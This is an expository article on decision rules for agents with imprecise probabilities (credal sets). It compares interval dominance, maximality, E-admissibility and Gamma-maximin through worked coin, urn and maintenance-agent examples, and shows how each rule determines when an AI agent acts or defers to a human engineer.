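# Decision rules under credal sets for AI agents choosing when to act or defer

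## Sets of probabilities and the choice to act, abstain or defer

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents what an agent believes when its evidence does not single out one of them. The idea comes from philosophy and statistics, and machine-learning researchers now use it for systems that have to make decisions with little data. An agent with one distribution can calculate the expected utility of each option and choose the option with the highest. An agent with a set of distributions gets a different figure from each, and the best option may depend on which distribution it uses, so it needs a further rule, such as interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility or Gamma-maximin. The choice of rule matters because an AI agent can often hand a decision to a person, and the rules differ on when it may do so and when it must.

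John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, and the statistician I. J. Good later held that most subjective probabilities can be placed only within an interval, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. From the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of rational belief on sets of probabilities. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a preference-based foundation for Gamma-maximin, which judges each option by its worst expected utility. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* brought the mathematics together.

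### When the evidence does not fix a probability

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives the example of a bet that pays $50 if it rains and costs $4 if it does not. For an agent that puts the chance of rain at 20% and values every dollar equally, the bet is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = $6.80. Refusing is worth $0, so the agent accepts. It would accept at any probability above about 7%, so a rough estimate of the chance of rain is enough. Imprecision makes the choice unclear only when the plausible probabilities fall on both sides of such a threshold.

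How precisely an agent can estimate a probability depends on its evidence. Someone who has tossed a biased coin thousands of times, and seen 83% heads and no pattern, should be very close to 83% confident of heads on the next toss. Someone who wonders whether the number of people born in 1984 was even has almost no evidence, but should still be about 50% confident that it was. In Elga's third case, a stranger on the street pulls three objects out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics or obvious symmetry for estimating the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and 18%, 54% and 91% all look arbitrary. A natural response is to give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

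A faster computer would not help, because the evidence is too limited to support a precise probability. Levi thought a precise number in such cases would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Elga tells the story to challenge this view. He argues that an agent with a range of probabilities may turn down bets that together guarantee a profit.

Another argument for ranges starts from a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) between the weight of evidence (how much there is) and its balance (which way it points). A single probability of 0.5 describes both a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed. With sets, the tested coin gets 0.5 and the untested one gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Conflicting evidence can also widen the range. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way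 a coin is biased, the agent may have plenty of evidence and still no good reason to settle on a number. The width of a range is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the agent knows.

Defenders of precise probability reply that a single distribution already captures the difference between the two coins, because it implies that one more toss should barely change the agent's opinion of the tested coin but should change its opinion of the untested coin a lot. That seems right, and it matters when the agent can gather more data. But in a one-off bet the two coins have the same expected utility, so the reply gives no reason to prefer the tested one.

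In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on red rather than blue, but also prefer to bet on "blue or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite, so no single distribution fits both. With a cautious decision rule, a set of distributions that fixes red at 1/3 and lets blue vary from 0 to 2/3 can accommodate both preferences. The pattern is weaker evidence for such sets than it may look, because some experiments suggest that it is rarer than researchers once believed, and a person who suspects that the urn is rigged could produce it with ordinary probabilities.

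For an agent that might defer, perhaps the most useful argument for credal sets is that they allow it to withhold judgment. An agent that has a single distribution and considers only expected value always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, because if one side has an expected value of 5, the other has −5. An agent with a credal set can find neither side acceptable when each has a negative expected value under some distribution in the set.

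### Credal sets, extreme points and expectations

A credal set is usually closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. Its extreme points are the members that are not weighted averages of other members. With two possible states of the world, a credal set is an interval of probabilities and its extreme points are the two ends. With three or more states, it can have any number of extreme points.

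The lower expectation of an option is its smallest expected utility over the credal set, and the upper expectation is its largest. Expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, so over a closed convex set it always reaches its smallest and largest values at extreme points, and with finitely many of these the agent need check nothing else. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Consider an option that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails:

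- at 0.28, its expected utility is 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 2 = 2.28, the lower expectation;
- at 0.70, it is 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 2 = 2.70, the upper expectation.

The agent might also have two bolder options, a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each paying 4 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The bet on tails is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, the bet on heads if it is above 2/3, and the mixed option in between. The credal set overlaps all three ranges. If an agent picked one probability from the set and maximised expected utility, that arbitrary pick would determine its action.

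The encyclopedia entry suggests thinking of the set as a committee, with each distribution as a member who has definite opinions. When the agent learns something, it conditions each distribution that gave this evidence a nonzero probability, and the updated distributions form the new set. The committee picture also suits machine learning, where the set can contain the predictions that remain plausible given the training data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) builds credal sets around a neural network's predictions in this way, and the sets grow when few training examples resemble the case at hand.

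### Rankings and choice sets

Some decision rules, such as Gamma-maximin, rank all the options by giving each a score. Because Gamma-maximin produces a complete ranking, it usually selects a single option regardless of how uncertain the agent is, as *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) points out. The other three rules return a choice set, meaning the options that the rule permits. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) uses the term this way, though some authors use it for the full menu on offer. A choice set may contain several options, and the rule then gives the agent no further basis for choosing among them.

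Two options can both survive a decision rule because they are equally good or because the agent cannot compare them. Slightly improving one option helps distinguish these cases. Suppose an agent must choose between a dollar bet that the stranger's next object is toothpaste and a dollar bet that it is a jellyfish. If the agent were indifferent, adding a cent to the toothpaste bet would make it choose that bet. If it cannot compare the bets, the extra cent will probably change nothing, because the jellyfish bet is still better by far more than a cent under some plausible distributions.

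Choice sets also respond to evidence. Troffaes notes that under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, a smaller credal set means a smaller set of permitted options. Gamma-maximin lacks this property, so an observer can infer little from its output alone about how much the agent knew. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues stress in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that E-admissibility supports no ranking of options, because whether it permits an option depends on the whole menu.

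### Acting, abstaining and deferring

An agent acts when it carries out one of the available options on its own judgment. It abstains when it takes no action and asks no one. It defers when it gives a human the decision or a veto over it.

The literature often treats abstaining and deferring as the same thing. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, describe an abstaining agent as one that refuses to act, "possibly deferring to a higher authority". They suggest scoring abstention with either a fixed penalty or the utility of whatever action the higher authority finally takes. These scores can differ widely. A fixed penalty makes sense if nobody takes over the task, but the value of deferring depends on who takes it over and how good they are at it.

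*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews two classic formulas, one for abstaining and one for deferring. In C. K. Chow's 1970 formula for abstention, a classifier loses 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount, less than one half, for declining to answer. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. In later work on learning to defer, the system compares its own expected loss with the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. An agent that is right 60% of the time should therefore keep a decision that an engineer would get right 55% of the time, however uncertain it is. If the agent is right 95% of the time and the engineer 99%, the agent should defer as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.04 on the same scale. Lin and colleagues treat clarifying questions as a separate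 case, in which the agent seeks information from a person but keeps control of what happens next.

Both formulas assume a single probability, which researchers have started to replace with a set of probabilities. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, applies interval dominance to whether a language model should answer. That is a choice between acting and abstaining, and it does not have to involve a human. Abstaining is not always safe, since a leaking pump, for example, keeps leaking while the agent does nothing.

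### A maintenance agent with three options

Suppose a maintenance agent has to deal with a faulty machine. Repair A works if a particular fault, E, is present and achieves nothing otherwise. Repair B works only if E is absent. The agent can also defer to an engineer, which has a fixed value d. Let p be the probability of E.

| Option | E present | E absent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 1 | 0 | p |
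| Repair B | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Defer to the engineer | d | d | d |

The agent's evidence leaves p anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. These numbers match an example from Schervish and colleagues, who give the constant option a value of 0.4. Each repair has a lower expectation of 0.25 and an upper expectation of 0.75, while deferring has the value d under every distribution. The expected utilities of the two repairs always add to 1, so whenever one is at its worst, the other is at its best. An agent that stored only the two ranges would lose that information.

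The value of asking the engineer, d, is the engineer's chance of choosing the right repair minus a penalty for the engineer's time and any delay. Treating d as a known constant is a simplification, since an agent may be as unsure about the engineer as it is about the machine.

### Decision trees and three kinds of chooser

Agents seldom make just one decision. The maintenance agent might first decide whether to run a diagnostic test, then see the result, then pick a repair. A decision tree represents such a sequence as branching paths, each ending in an outcome with a utility. The agent picks the branch at a choice node, while events outside its control determine the branch at a chance node. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach.

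An agent partway through a decision tree can treat the rest as a new problem or as the continuation of its original plan. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) calls a solution subtree perfect when both approaches lead to the same choices. When they conflict, what the agent does depends on what kind of chooser it is. A myopic chooser picks whatever looks best now and ignores what it will choose later. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices by working backwards from the end of the tree, and takes them as fixed when it plans. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would choose differently when treating the rest as a new problem.

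Ellsberg's urn can drive all three apart, in a problem adapted from *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013). The agent ranks options by their lower expectation. It must pick one of two tickets before someone tosses a fair coin and draws a marble:

- The fixed ticket pays 100 if the coin lands heads and the marble is blue, or if the coin lands tails and the marble is yellow. It also pays 1 whatever happens.
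- The flexible ticket lets the agent pick a colour after the toss but before the draw. It can always bet on red for a prize of 100. Alternatively, it can bet on blue after heads, or on yellow after tails, for the same prize plus a sure bonus of 2.

Before the toss, the best plan is to take the flexible ticket and bet on blue after heads and yellow after tails. Blue and yellow together make up two thirds of the urn, so this plan wins with probability exactly 1/3 whatever the mix of the two colours, and it is worth about 35.3. The fixed ticket is worth 34.3, and always betting on red is worth 33.3. After the toss, only one of the two bets applies, so the uncertainty about the mix no longer cancels out. If the coin lands heads, the urn might contain no blue marbles, so the bet on blue has a lower expectation of 2 and the agent now prefers red. The same happens with yellow after tails.

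The myopic chooser takes the flexible ticket to pursue the best plan, then switches to red and ends up with an option worth 33.3. The sophisticated chooser foresees the switch and takes the fixed ticket, worth 34.3. The resolute chooser carries out the plan and gets 35.3, exactly 1 more than the sophisticated chooser in every possible outcome, but it has to act against its own ranking at the second choice. An agent that has a single probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule never faces this conflict, because the plan with the highest expected utility at the start remains the best at every later node it might reach.

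## Four decision rules applied to one problem

Troffaes compares decision rules on a version of the biased-coin problem with six options. The probability of heads, p, is again anywhere from 0.28 to 0.70. Options 1 to 3 are the same as in the earlier example: the bet on heads, the bet on tails and the compromise between them. Option 4 also favours tails, but has a smaller prize than option 2. Option 5 pays 2.35 either way. Option 6 is a riskier bet on heads, with a slightly higher prize than option 1 and a small loss on tails.

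| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

All four rules would maximise expected utility if the agent knew p, but each gives a different answer when p could lie anywhere in the range.

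### What each rule permits

In the definitions below, M is the credal set and E(a, P) is the expected utility of option a under distribution P. L(a) and U(a) are the lower and upper expectations of a.

Interval dominance permits option a if U(a) ≥ L(b) for every option b. It treats an option as clearly inferior if its most favourable estimate is below another option's least favourable one. Troffaes cites a 2003 paper by Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini on diagnosing dementia for this form of the rule. In 1983, Henry Kyburg had discussed a much stricter version, which permits an option only if its lower expectation is at least as high as every other option's upper expectation. Bradley points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that this version often permits nothing. It would permit none of the six coin options. Under the usual version, an option's upper expectation must be at least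 2.35, the highest lower expectation. Only option 4 falls short, so the choice set is 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.

Maximality permits a if, for every other option b, there is some P in M with E(a, P) ≥ E(b, P). It is a unanimity principle, since it rules out an option only when a single rival has higher expected utility under every distribution in M. Walley, who championed the rule, also interpreted it in terms of prices. If L(b − a) is above zero, the agent should be willing to pay a small fee to swap a for b.

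Option 6 fails this test because option 1 has a higher expected utility at every p from 0.28 to 0.70. The difference is 0.3 − 0.4p, which falls from 0.188 at p = 0.28 to 0.02 at p = 0.70. Interval dominance does not rule out option 6 because it compares option 1 at p = 0.28 with option 6 at p = 0.70, although the coin cannot have both biases at once. Maximality compares the two options at the same p each time, and it permits options 1, 2, 3 and 5.

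E-admissibility (the E stands for expectation) permits a if there is some P in M with E(a, P) ≥ E(b, P) for every option b. Isaac Levi formulated the rule in 1974. I. J. Good had described something similar in 1952, and Schervish and colleagues find a precursor in Leonard Savage's 1954 discussion of group decisions. The rationale is that an agent should choose an option only if it is best in expectation under at least one distribution the agent considers plausible. In Levi's own theory, the rule is only the first step, and other considerations, such as how badly each option could turn out, then narrow the choice.

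Options 1, 2 and 3 are each best for some values of p, but option 5 never is. It is better than option 3 only if p is below 0.35, and better than option 2 only if p is above 0.4125. It comes closest to being best at p = 0.4, where it is worth 2.35 and options 2 and 3 are both worth 2.40. Maximality still permits option 5 because no single option is better than it across the whole range.

Gamma-maximin permits a if L(a) ≥ L(b) for every option b. The name comes from Γ, which many authors write for the set of distributions. Kofler and Menges studied the rule in a 1976 book, more than a decade before Gilboa and Schmeidler's work on it. Troffaes describes it as the best an agent can do in a game against nature, if nature picks the distribution that minimises the agent's expected gain. If the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, the rule reduces to comparing the worst outcome of each option.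 In the coin problem it picks option 5, where L is 2.35, just above the 2.28 of option 3.

Despite that small advantage, option 5 is worse than option 3 for every p above 0.35, which is five sixths of the range. It can be worse by as much as 0.35, and it is never better by more than 0.07. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, call the rule overpessimistic and consider a weighted average of the lower and upper expectations instead. In the coin problem, option 5 ranks first only if the lower expectation gets more than about 83% of the weight, and option 3 ranks first if it gets between about 14% and 83%.

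As stated, all four rules can permit an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose a coin could have any bias from 0 to 1, and the agent can bet either that the next toss lands heads or that the next ten tosses all do, winning £1 if the bet is right. The ten-toss bet never pays unless the one-toss bet does. But both have a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1, and they tie if the coin always or never lands heads, so all four rules permit the ten-toss bet. Troffaes avoids this by removing such options before applying a rule. None of the six coin options would be removed. Bradley shows that this repair is fragile. If the ten-toss bet also pays a tiny bonus whatever happens, it is slightly better than the one-toss bet when heads is impossible, so it is no longer removed, and Gamma-maximin selects it.

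### Why the choice sets nest

Short proofs show that, in every decision problem, three of the four choice sets are nested and Gamma-maximin selects only maximal options.

Every E-admissible option is maximal. An option that is best under some distribution P does at least as well as each rival under P, so no rival is better under every distribution.

Every maximal option survives interval dominance. Suppose interval dominance rules out a because L(b) > U(a) for some b. Then under any P in M, E(b, P) ≥ L(b) > U(a) ≥ E(a, P). So b is better than a under every distribution in M, and maximality rules out a as well.

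Every Gamma-maximin option is maximal. Suppose b has higher expected utility than a under every distribution, and let P be the distribution that gives b its lowest expected utility. Then L(b) = E(b, P) > E(a, P) ≥ L(a), so a does not have the highest lower expectation and is not Gamma-maximin.

Nothing similar links Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility. In the coin problem their choice sets do not even overlap.

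*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) shows that maximality and E-admissibility differ in the order of their quantifiers. An option is maximal if, for every rival, some distribution in the credal set supports choosing the option over that rival. The distribution may be different for each rival. An option is E-admissible if a single distribution supports choosing it over every rival. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) compares this to a politician with a panel of experts. Under E-admissibility, the politician may choose a policy only if some expert considers it the best. Under maximality, the politician may choose it if, for each alternative, some expert prefers the policy, even if it is a different expert each time.

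Jansen and colleagues also define an intermediate rule, which lets the agent use a different distribution for each rival as long as the distributions are close together. Option 5 needs a p of at least 0.4125 against option 2 and at most 0.35 against option 3, so it passes once the rule allows a difference of about 0.06 in p. This helps distinguish a near miss from an option that is maximal only because the experts disagree widely.

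### What happens when the agent can randomise

The argument for maximality over E-admissibility looks weaker when the agent can choose mixtures of options. Suppose it chooses option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80%. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.40 if the coin lands heads, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.40 if it lands tails. This mixture is better than option 5 whatever the coin's bias, so if it is available, maximality rules out option 5, like E-admissibility. Gamma-maximin would choose the mixture instead of option 5.

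No mixture of other options can beat an E-admissible option a under every distribution in the credal set. Because a is E-admissible, it is best under some distribution P in the set. Every other option is therefore worth at most E(a, P) under P, and so is any mixture of them.

Conversely, if M is closed and convex and the agent can choose any mixture, then for every option that is not E-admissible, some mixture has higher expected utility under every distribution in M. Suppose that under each distribution in M, some option is better than a. Imagine a game in which the agent picks a mixture, an opponent picks a distribution P from M, and the agent scores the expected utility of its mixture minus that of a. The agent's best score against any given P is positive, and since M is closed, these best scores have a smallest value, which is also positive. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the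 agent can guarantee at least that score with a single mixture, picked before it knows P. Maximality therefore rules out a, so maximality and E-admissibility coincide.

David Pearce proved a version of this in 1984 for the set of all possible distributions, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane recount in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. Walley's book gives the result for closed convex sets, and Schervish and colleagues give another proof.

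Bradley is not persuaded by this. He asks why, if the agent has to choose from a particular menu, it should matter that an option would look bad on a larger one. That is a fair question when the agent cannot randomise, but a software agent usually can, and then it faces the larger menu.

A random mixture of permitted options need not itself be permitted. An agent that follows E-admissibility and has no further basis for choosing might pick among options 1, 2 and 3 with equal chances. That mixture is worth 2 + p/3, which is less than option 3's 2 + p at every p in the range, so it is not E-admissible. The permitted mixtures are those whose options are all best under the same distribution, as options 2 and 3 are at p = 0.4.

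### Credal sets with missing edges or gaps

The proofs above use the fact that M is closed. Without it, Gamma-maximin is the easiest rule to find a counterexample for. Suppose deferral is worth 0.4 to the maintenance agent from earlier, but the probability of the fault can now be anything above 0.4 and up to 0.75. Repair A is then better than deferring under every distribution, but its expected utility can be arbitrarily close to 0.4. The two options therefore have the same score, and Gamma-maximin treats them as tied.

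Schervish and colleagues also found a case where maximality and E-admissibility disagree despite mixtures. There are three states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, where p₁ is at most 1/3. The credal set contains the distributions with p₂ below 2p₁, and also those with p₂ exactly equal to 2p₁ if p₁ is above 0.2. The agent has three options:

- f pays 0.2 in every state;
- g pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise;
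- h pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states, so its expected utility is 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂.

Option h is never best. If p₁ is at most 0.2, then p₂ is below 2p₁ and f is better. If p₁ is above 0.2, h is worth at most 0.2 and g is worth more. But no mixture of f and g beats h under every distribution. Option f alone ties with h along the edge where p₂ = 2p₁. Adding any share of g makes the mixture better than h along that edge, but worse than h for some distributions with p₁ just below 0.2. So h is maximal even when mixtures are available, although it is not E-admissible.

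The rules disagree only because the credal set excludes the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), at which all three options are worth 0.2. Including it would make h E-admissible but would not change the result under maximality. An agent could not determine from any realistic amount of data whether such a boundary point belongs in its credal set, so the disagreement matters more in theory than in practice. Using closed sets avoids the problem.

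Gaps inside the set are a more practical concern. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that E-admissibility, extended to sets of any shape, can reveal whether a particular distribution is in the set. If p is the probability that a coin lands heads, their test for p = 0.4 reduces to three options: a sure 0.4, a bet that pays 1 on heads, and a bet that pays 2/3 on tails. All three have the same expected value at p = 0.4, but at any other p one of the bets is worth more than the sure 0.4. The agent therefore permits the sure option only if p = 0.4 is in its credal set.

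Now suppose the agent considers only p = 0.3 and p = 0.5 possible. Maximality still permits the sure option, because the sure option is better than the bet on heads at 0.3 and better than the bet on tails at 0.5. Maximality always permits the same options for these two values as for the whole interval between them.

Whether a credal set must be convex could matter for an agent that knows two parts of a machine fail independently but does not know how often. Suppose both parts have the same failure rate, either 10% or 90%. Under the average of these two distributions, one part failing makes the other much more likely to fail. The agent therefore does not believe the average is possible, but a convex set has to include it. Most of the algorithms and theorems for credal sets assume convexity, which is a reason to keep using convex sets despite this drawback.

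### Rankings, independence and changing menus

An agent that maximises expected utility under one distribution has a complete ranking of its options, and the ranking satisfies independence. Independence means that mixing every option with the same gamble, at the same odds, does not change the choice. None of the four rules keeps both properties.

Gamma-maximin still ranks the options, which is convenient when the agent needs a single number, such as the value of running a test before it acts. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that the other three rules need an extra convention for picking from the choice set to produce such a number.

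But Gamma-maximin violates independence, as an example from Bradley shows. A coin may have any bias. Bet c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and bet d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. Their lower expectations are £0 and £2, so an agent using Gamma-maximin chooses d. In a second version, the payoff also depends on a fair die. If the die lands odd, the chosen bet pays as before. If it lands even, the agent gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whichever bet it chose. Averaged over the die, c now yields £5 on heads and £3 on tails, while d yields £1 and £7. The lower expectations are now £3 and £1, so the agent chooses c.

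The agent has a reason to switch. The extra prize pays on tails and c pays on heads, so together they protect the agent against the unknown bias. The dispute is whether that protection justifies letting an irrelevant branch affect the choice, and it gets sharper when the agent makes several decisions in a row.

E-admissibility and maximality satisfy independence because, under any given distribution, the extra gamble adds the same amount to every option. Interval dominance violates it. When option 5 is available, interval dominance rules out option 4. But if the agent combines each of them with option 1 at even odds, the ranges are 1.71 to 2.03 with option 4 and 1.74 to 2.58 with option 5. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both combinations, even though option 5 is better than option 4 at every p.

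| Rule | Ranks all options | Respects independence | Needs only pairwise comparisons | Never permits an option that a mixture beats under every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximality | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| E-admissibility | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gamma-maximin | Yes | No | Yes | No |

E-admissibility gives up consistency across menus. It permits option 5 when the only alternative is option 2 or when the only alternative is option 3, but not when both are available. Bradley counts this against the rule and concludes that maximality is hard to improve on, although he regards maximality as too permissive to be a full account of rational choice. The objection seems weaker if the agent can randomise. When options 2 and 3 are both available, the agent can randomise between them to get something better than option 5, which it cannot do with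 only one of them, so it has a reason to reject option 5 only from the larger menu.

Combining E-admissibility with Gamma-maximin can create a flaw that neither rule has on its own. Levi suggested choosing the E-admissible option with the highest lower expectation. When only options 3 and 5 are available, both are E-admissible, and an agent following this rule picks option 5. If option 2 is added, option 5 is no longer E-admissible and the agent switches to option 3, so its choice changes because of an option it does not choose. Bradley credits Teddy Seidenfeld with pointing out this flaw.

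### Axioms behind the rules

Another way to compare rules is to ask which principles an agent must accept to arrive at each one. The usual tool is a choice function, which takes any menu and returns the options that the agent does not reject. A choice function can be defined without probabilities. The task is then to find conditions on the agent's rejections which guarantee that some credal set and some rule would produce them.

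Seidenfeld and colleagues give axioms for E-admissibility and its extension to non-convex sets. Adding options to a menu cannot make a rejected option acceptable, and neither can removing other rejected options. Independence must hold, and if the agent would reject an option with all mixtures available, it must also reject that option without them. The remaining axioms concern continuity and dominance. Gamma-maximin fails independence and maximality fails the mixture axiom, so the axioms distinguish both rules from E-admissibility. They are necessary for E-admissibility but not quite sufficient, because they also allow utilities that vary slightly between states of the world.

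De Bock provides necessary and sufficient conditions for both maximality and E-admissibility. He starts from judgments about which gambles are better than doing nothing. An agent may also judge that a set of gambles contains at least one such gamble, without knowing which. The two rules differ in whether this kind of judgment is enough to reject an option. Suppose the agent holds option 5 and can swap it for option 2 or option 3. At every p, at least one of the swaps is an improvement, but neither is an improvement at every p. The agent rejects option 5 under E-admissibility but not under maximality, which requires a particular swap to be an improvement at every p. In *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, De Bock and De Cooman (2021) place both rules, along with ordinary expected utility, in a single family of choice functions.

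The axiomatic approach is also useful in practice when nobody has specified a credal set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) starts from a finite list of options that a person definitely rejects from given menus. Its algorithm finds which other options the person must reject to be consistent with E-admissibility, and rules out no others.

### Computing the choice set

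A table is enough for two states and six options. Larger problems are usually solved with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. To calculate a lower expectation, for example, the program minimises an option's expected utility over all probabilities that are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy the bounds that define the credal set.

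Gamma-maximin needs one such program per option. Interval dominance also needs the upper expectation of every option except the one with the highest lower expectation, which always survives. For k options, that makes 2k − 1 programs (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021, *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance*). Maximality may require a separate program for every ordered pair of options.

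E-admissibility sounds as if it should be the hardest to check, because the agent has to search the whole credal set for a distribution that suits the option. Utkin and Augustin showed that one linear program per option is enough. To test option a, the program looks for probabilities that satisfy the usual constraints and also, for every other option b, the condition

Σ (u(a, s) − u(b, s)) × p(s) ≥ 0,

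where u(a, s) is the utility of a in state s, p(s) is the probability of that state, and the sum runs over all states. If such probabilities exist, a is E-admissible. For option 5 in the coin problem, the condition for option 2 requires p ≥ 0.4125 and the one for option 3 requires p ≤ 0.35, so there is no solution. For option 3, any p from 0.4 to 2/3 will do.

| Rule | Linear programs for k options | For 256 options |
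|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | k | 256 |
| E-admissibility | k, each with extra constraints | 256 |
| Interval dominance | 2k − 1 | 511 |
| Maximality, checking every pair | k(k − 1) | 65,280 |
| Maximality, after sorting | k − 1 to k(k − 1)/2 | 255 to 32,640 |

The sorting method in the last row comes from *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019). The method picks any distribution in the credal set and sorts the options by expected utility under it. The top option is E-admissible and therefore maximal. An option that is worse than another under every distribution is also worse under this one, so the algorithm only has to compare each option with those above it. It can also stop each comparison once it has determined the sign of the answer. In tests with up to 64 states and 256 options, the algorithm was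 faster than the alternatives in every scenario.

Interval dominance takes less computation than maximality and keeps every maximal option, so it can be used as a first filter, as Troffaes had suggested. In the 2019 tests, the filter sped up only one of the three main algorithms, and the new algorithm was fastest without it.

Interval dominance still has an advantage when a system stores only a range for each option. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* notes that it needs only these ranges, whereas maximality and E-admissibility need the full credal set. Löhr and colleagues, however, leave interval dominance out of their list of principal candidates for acting on a credal set. The advantage also matters less in sequential problems, where Troffaes notes that interval dominance rules out the shortcuts of dynamic programming.

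Mixtures change the amount of computation again. Utkin and Augustin find the best Gamma-maximin mixture with a single linear program. A simpler method lists every extreme point of the credal set, but a set over m states can have up to m! of these, or over 3.6 million for ten states. Finding all E-admissible mixtures can take up to k! programs, although Troffaes expects far fewer in most cases.

If the credal set has only a few known extreme points, the agent can check three of the four rules at those points without linear programming. E-admissibility also requires checking the points in between. In the coin problem, option 2 is best at p = 0.28 and option 1 is best at p = 0.70, but option 3 is best for much of the range between them. A system that builds its credal set from several models' predictions and all the averages between them can therefore miss such a compromise if it only checks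 which option is best under each model.

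## Deferral as an option, and deferral as the response to an undecided choice

A developer can build deferral into an agent in two ways. The first makes deferral an option with its own value, which the decision rule compares with the other options. The second makes deferral a fallback. The agent applies its rule only to the actions it could take, and asks a human whenever the rule leaves more than one. These designs have very different effects, although both could be described as "ask when unsure". Under Gamma-maximin, an agent asks readily if deferral is an option, but almost never if it is only a fallback.

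### Deferral with a value of its own

The maintenance agent treats deferral as a priced option. Its two repairs are worth p and 1 − p, with p between 0.25 and 0.75, and asking the engineer is worth d. At d = 0.4, the three rules that Schervish and colleagues compare each give a different answer:

- Gamma-maximin requires deferral, which has a lower expectation of 0.4, against 0.25 for each repair.
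- E-admissibility forbids deferral. Repair A is worth more than 0.4 whenever p is above 0.4, and repair B is worth more than 0.4 whenever p is below 0.6. Every p in the range meets at least one of these conditions, so deferral is never best.
- Maximality permits all three options. Deferral is better than repair A at p = 0.25 and better than repair B at p = 0.75, so neither repair beats it throughout. It does not beat either repair throughout, and neither repair always beats the other.

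Interval dominance also permits everything, because no option has an upper expectation below 0.4.

E-admissibility rules out deferral, even though it is the only option whose value the agent knows, because one of the repairs is worth at least 0.5 whatever p is, so deferral is certain to be second best or worse. But the agent does not know which repair that is, and the other may be worth only 0.25, a risk that is all that counts under Gamma-maximin.

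The verdicts change as d, the value of deferring to the engineer, increases. Maximality rules out deferral only if one repair is better at every p, which requires d < 0.25. E-admissibility permits deferral if d is at least as large as both p and 1 − p for some p in the range. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.5, where both equal 0.5, so d must be at least 0.5. Each repair remains permissible under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance until d exceeds 0.75, the most that the repair could be worth.

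| Value of deferring | Gamma-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality and interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Either repair | Either repair | Either repair |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Defer | Either repair | Either repair or defer |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Defer | Either repair or defer | Either repair or defer |
| Above 0.75 | Defer | Defer | Defer |

At exactly 0.25, all three options tie under Gamma-maximin. At exactly 0.5, E-admissibility already permits deferral, and at exactly 0.75, every rule except Gamma-maximin still permits the repairs.

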